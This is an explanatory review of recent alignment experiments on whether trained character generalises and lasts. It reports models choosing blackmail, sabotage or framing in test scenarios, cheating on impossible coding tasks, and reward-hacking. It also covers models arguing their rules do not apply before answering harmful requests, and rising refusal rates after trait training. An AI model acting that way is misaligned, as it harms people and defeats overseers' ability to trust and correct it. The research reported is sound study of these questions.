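Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour could spread in the same way. They had a language model write realistic conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields. In one conversation, the assistant has cited a medical trial that nobody can find, and the user is about to publish a claim about it. A good answer retracts the claim. These conversations made up 5% of the training data for one model. A comparison model had the same amount of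 training on ordinary data only.

The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed for other purposes, and its average score over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. In a stricter version, all the special conversations were about health, and the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, it avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40% of the time, while the comparison model did so 14% of the time.

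The most informative control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, and it produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. So the gains came from what the training rewarded rather than the subject matter. More frequent refusals explain only part of the gains. The model trained on the traits refused 24% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13%, but when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

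This is good evidence for generalisation, but it concerns fifteen traits together. It doesn't show that rewarding honesty alone would produce honesty everywhere, or that the traits form a single quality. Scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated across OpenAI's models (average rank correlation 0.11).

How well a trait generalises also depends on what the examples contain. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime, and it did one of these 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Fine-tuning on conversations in which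 the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma reduced it to about 1%, with a small fraction of the data.

Training examples alone may not determine which concept a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them identically. The models could still end up with different values. An engineer who rewards honest acts therefore can't assume that a model will learn honesty from those acts alone.

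### Moral rewards in repeated games

In games, researchers can state a moral reward exactly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. The researchers called the moves "action1" and "action2" in the instructions so that the model could not simply recall descriptions of the game from its training data.

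One reward was utilitarian and equalled the two players' combined points. Cooperating always adds 2 to this total, raising it from 4 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the other defects. Another reward, based on duty, penalised the model for defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round; otherwise it was zero. A model with the utilitarian reward should therefore cooperate even with a habitual defector, whereas the duty-based reward gives it no reason to prefer either move against such a player.

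Tennant and colleagues report that the model learned moral strategies, that moral rewards could undo an earlier selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other games with similar scoring. One training opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. Against this opponent, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, alternating between cooperation and defection earns 2, and constant defection soon earns only 1. Cooperation with a tit-for-tat player is therefore weak evidence of a moral disposition, since a far-sighted selfish player would also cooperate.

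An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, object that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a moral principle. They trained Qwen-3-4B, another small model, on written dilemmas that people disagree about, rewarding both its decisions and its reasoning. On dilemmas it had not seen, its alignment score, measured from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 after utilitarian training and by 0.450 after duty-based training.

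These dilemmas are more varied than games, but Claude Sonnet 4 decided which action each moral theory favoured, so the scores measure agreement with another language model's reading of the theories. The theories also often favoured the same action. For the first of the two actions in each dilemma, the verdicts of duty-based ethics and virtue ethics had a correlation of 0.73, so many dilemmas could not show which of the two theories a model was following.

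Selfishness can generalise too. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own points in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and also became more selfish in money-division tests and on a narcissism questionnaire. So generalisation, like sustainability, does not explain why training should produce kindness rather than selfishness.

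### Whether character and ability can improve together

In the OpenAI study, the model trained on good traits matched or beat the comparison model on every test of ability.

| Test | Comparison model | Model trained on traits |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% |

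Of the four gains, only those in science and software were statistically significant. One small drawback was that the model refused 2.7% of requests in ordinary conversation instead of 1.5%.

Grietzer's condition of joint improvement is much stronger than this, because it requires an unlimited path of improvement for every ability that developers need to reward. No finite experiment can establish that. A nice manager and a ruthless one may do equally well for years before the only remaining improvements require ruthlessness. The more useful question is what happens to a trained disposition when it conflicts with improving a rewarded ability.

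### When later training rewards the opposite

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) set up a conflict between price and rules in an invented world. A model chooses one of five ships for a trading run, and can pick either the cheapest or the one that satisfies a charter of seven rules. They first trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on a large collection of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest ship was also the one the charter required. When the charter later required a different ship from the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

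Changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favour price over the charter reduced this figure to 13%. A few contrary examples also reduced the preference for the cheapest ship from 92% to 46% in a model trained on documents about maximising profit, so the charter was not unusually fragile.

The model that had abandoned the charter still recited and endorsed its rules in conversation about as often as the model that followed them. The experiment thus produced a model that had the concept but did not act on it. The model that followed the charter also kept choosing the charter's ship as its price rose, while the other was much less likely to choose it when the extra cost was high.

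One can read the result as support for Grietzer's condition, since adherence to the charter lasted as long as it never conflicted with what training rewarded, and collapsed after a few conflicts. But another experiment by Baines and colleagues is harder to reconcile with his account. They replaced the examples with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheapest ship again always satisfied the charter. In a version of the model Gemma that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents made a difference of only 8%, compared with 34% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model mostly chose the cheapest ship, even though no reward had ever favoured price over the charter. It may have settled on price because comparing five prices is easier than applying seven rules.

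Khursheed and colleagues studied a more realistic character by training gpt-oss-20b on constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave. These had five rules: to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of this training, the original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests had risen from 8% to 82%. The models with a trained character had reached 60%, but they had nearly caught up after 120 steps.

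Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on other requests slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm took about as long to change as the others, so the delay did not depend on that rule.

The trained character did affect how the models reasoned. In 92% of the cases where they gave a harmful answer, they first argued in their written reasoning that their rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of such cases. So the trained models seem to have kept their rules but narrowed what the rules covered. Critics of Ngo's proposal saw this danger in virtue words, which people can interpret to suit themselves.

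### What survives when nothing pushes against it

Other parts of the character lasted better. After training that rewarded cheating at coding, the models with a trained character learned to cheat at it too, but on short writing tasks they still cheated only about half as often as the original model. The taste for the listed cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded, even after training that did not oppose it.

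These two preferences are hard to reconcile with any theory that a disposition lasts because of its content. Choosing a cheese does nothing to bring about more such choices, yet the cheese preference outlasted one that a constitution had presented as the basis of all the other rules. A disposition can evidently last because later training doesn't bear on it. Khursheed and colleagues also found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference to how well they lasted. Reasons helped Claude to generalise, so they may do more to extend a disposition to new situations than to preserve it. But each constitution had only one training run, on one fairly small model.

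Several milder tests suggest that a trained character can survive if nothing attacks it directly. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gave two released models further training on harmless, unrelated material. The model first trained on documents about its specification kept the intended behaviour better, though the comparison rests on a single training run. However, Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which some effects of training on such documents disappeared during ordinary capabilities training.

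Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested their models under direct pressure from users by telling them to play a careless medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on health questions fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on good traits fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both improved by a similar amount when told to play a careful adviser, so training on good traits had not just made the model less responsive to instructions.

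It also kept more of its good behaviour after the fine-tuning on bad medical advice described earlier. On the three tests unrelated to health, its scores fell by an average of 0.26 less than the other model's. But this time the other model had had no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long course of reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change, whatever behaviour it rewarded.

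### Memory and inheritance

Whether a behavior lasts may depend more on how a system learns than on what it has learned. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) trained simple artificial learners among people and then moved them to an environment that rewarded only completing the task. A network that learned only from its newest experience went from breaking the social norm less than 0.1% of the time before the move to at least 99.9% of the time afterwards. A network that kept replaying all its old experience broke the norm no more than 0.01% of the time after the move.

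Replay can also preserve bad habits. When the task-only environment came first, some learners that replayed all their past experience still broke the norm about 10% of the time, even after a much longer period among people. These learners keep behaving as they did early on because they are still training on that behavior, and what the behavior is need not matter.

Dispositions can also pass from one model to the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a model learned a liking for owls from text, and each later model learned only from numbers that its predecessor had generated. The preference appeared in none of 300 answers from the original model, 56% of test answers in the first generation, and 21% in the tenth. It fell by an average of about 10% per generation, although much of the decline came early. The preference lasted longer than one might expect for something nobody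 was rewarding, but a self-sustaining commitment would have to hold steady or grow.

### Consistent answers to moral questions

Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, measured a different kind of stability. Their test, VirtueMap, has seven everyday dilemmas with five possible responses each. In one, a colleague asks you to keep quiet about a mistake they made in a spreadsheet. Models from nine families each ranked the responses from most to least ethical three to six times, with the responses presented in random order.

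Consistency averaged 90.3%, meaning that a model that ranked the same five responses to a dilemma twice put about nine of the ten pairs in the same order. Random rankings would agree on five. The models therefore did not choose their answers at random or by position on the page.

This is evidence that the models answer consistently, but not that they have a lasting commitment. They lost nothing by putting the honest response first, and they were not trained between attempts. The two charter models in Baines's experiment gave similar answers about their rules but acted very differently. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos say their results don't show that models have virtues.

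VirtueMap is also relevant to whether people agree about virtues. It ranks responses by how much of a given virtue they show. More than 100 people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept only those that at least 95% confirmed. That is impressive agreement about fairly detailed acts, but respondents saw each proposed ranking before judging it, which probably made them more likely to accept it.

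### The conditions without a direct test

None of these experiments tests self-supply. The repeated prisoner's dilemma comes closest, because cooperating with a tit-for-tat player makes that player cooperate in the next round. But a player cannot spend its points on anything, so cooperation never builds up resources for more cooperation.

None of these experiments tests Grietzer's full condition about better ratings, which requires the rating system itself to improve with each round of training. Kutasov and colleagues did show that a model can help improve the material that trains it. They had Claude rewrite the advice in their training conversations to fit its constitution more closely, and leaving out this step raised the rate of misconduct from about 1% to 19%.

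Grietzer's central claim about stability is also untested, because all these studies trained models to act on a value and none compared that with training models to promote the value by acting on it. Researchers could train two models on the same honest acts. The first model would get further tasks and tools that make honest work easier if it worked honestly, while the second would get the same tasks and tools whatever it did. Both would then go through the same training, which would occasionally reward dishonesty. If Grietzer is right, the first model should stay honest longer.

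In late November 2026, Grietzer's project page still listed experimental work with the machine-learning researcher Joel Lehman as in progress, and no results from it appear to have been published.
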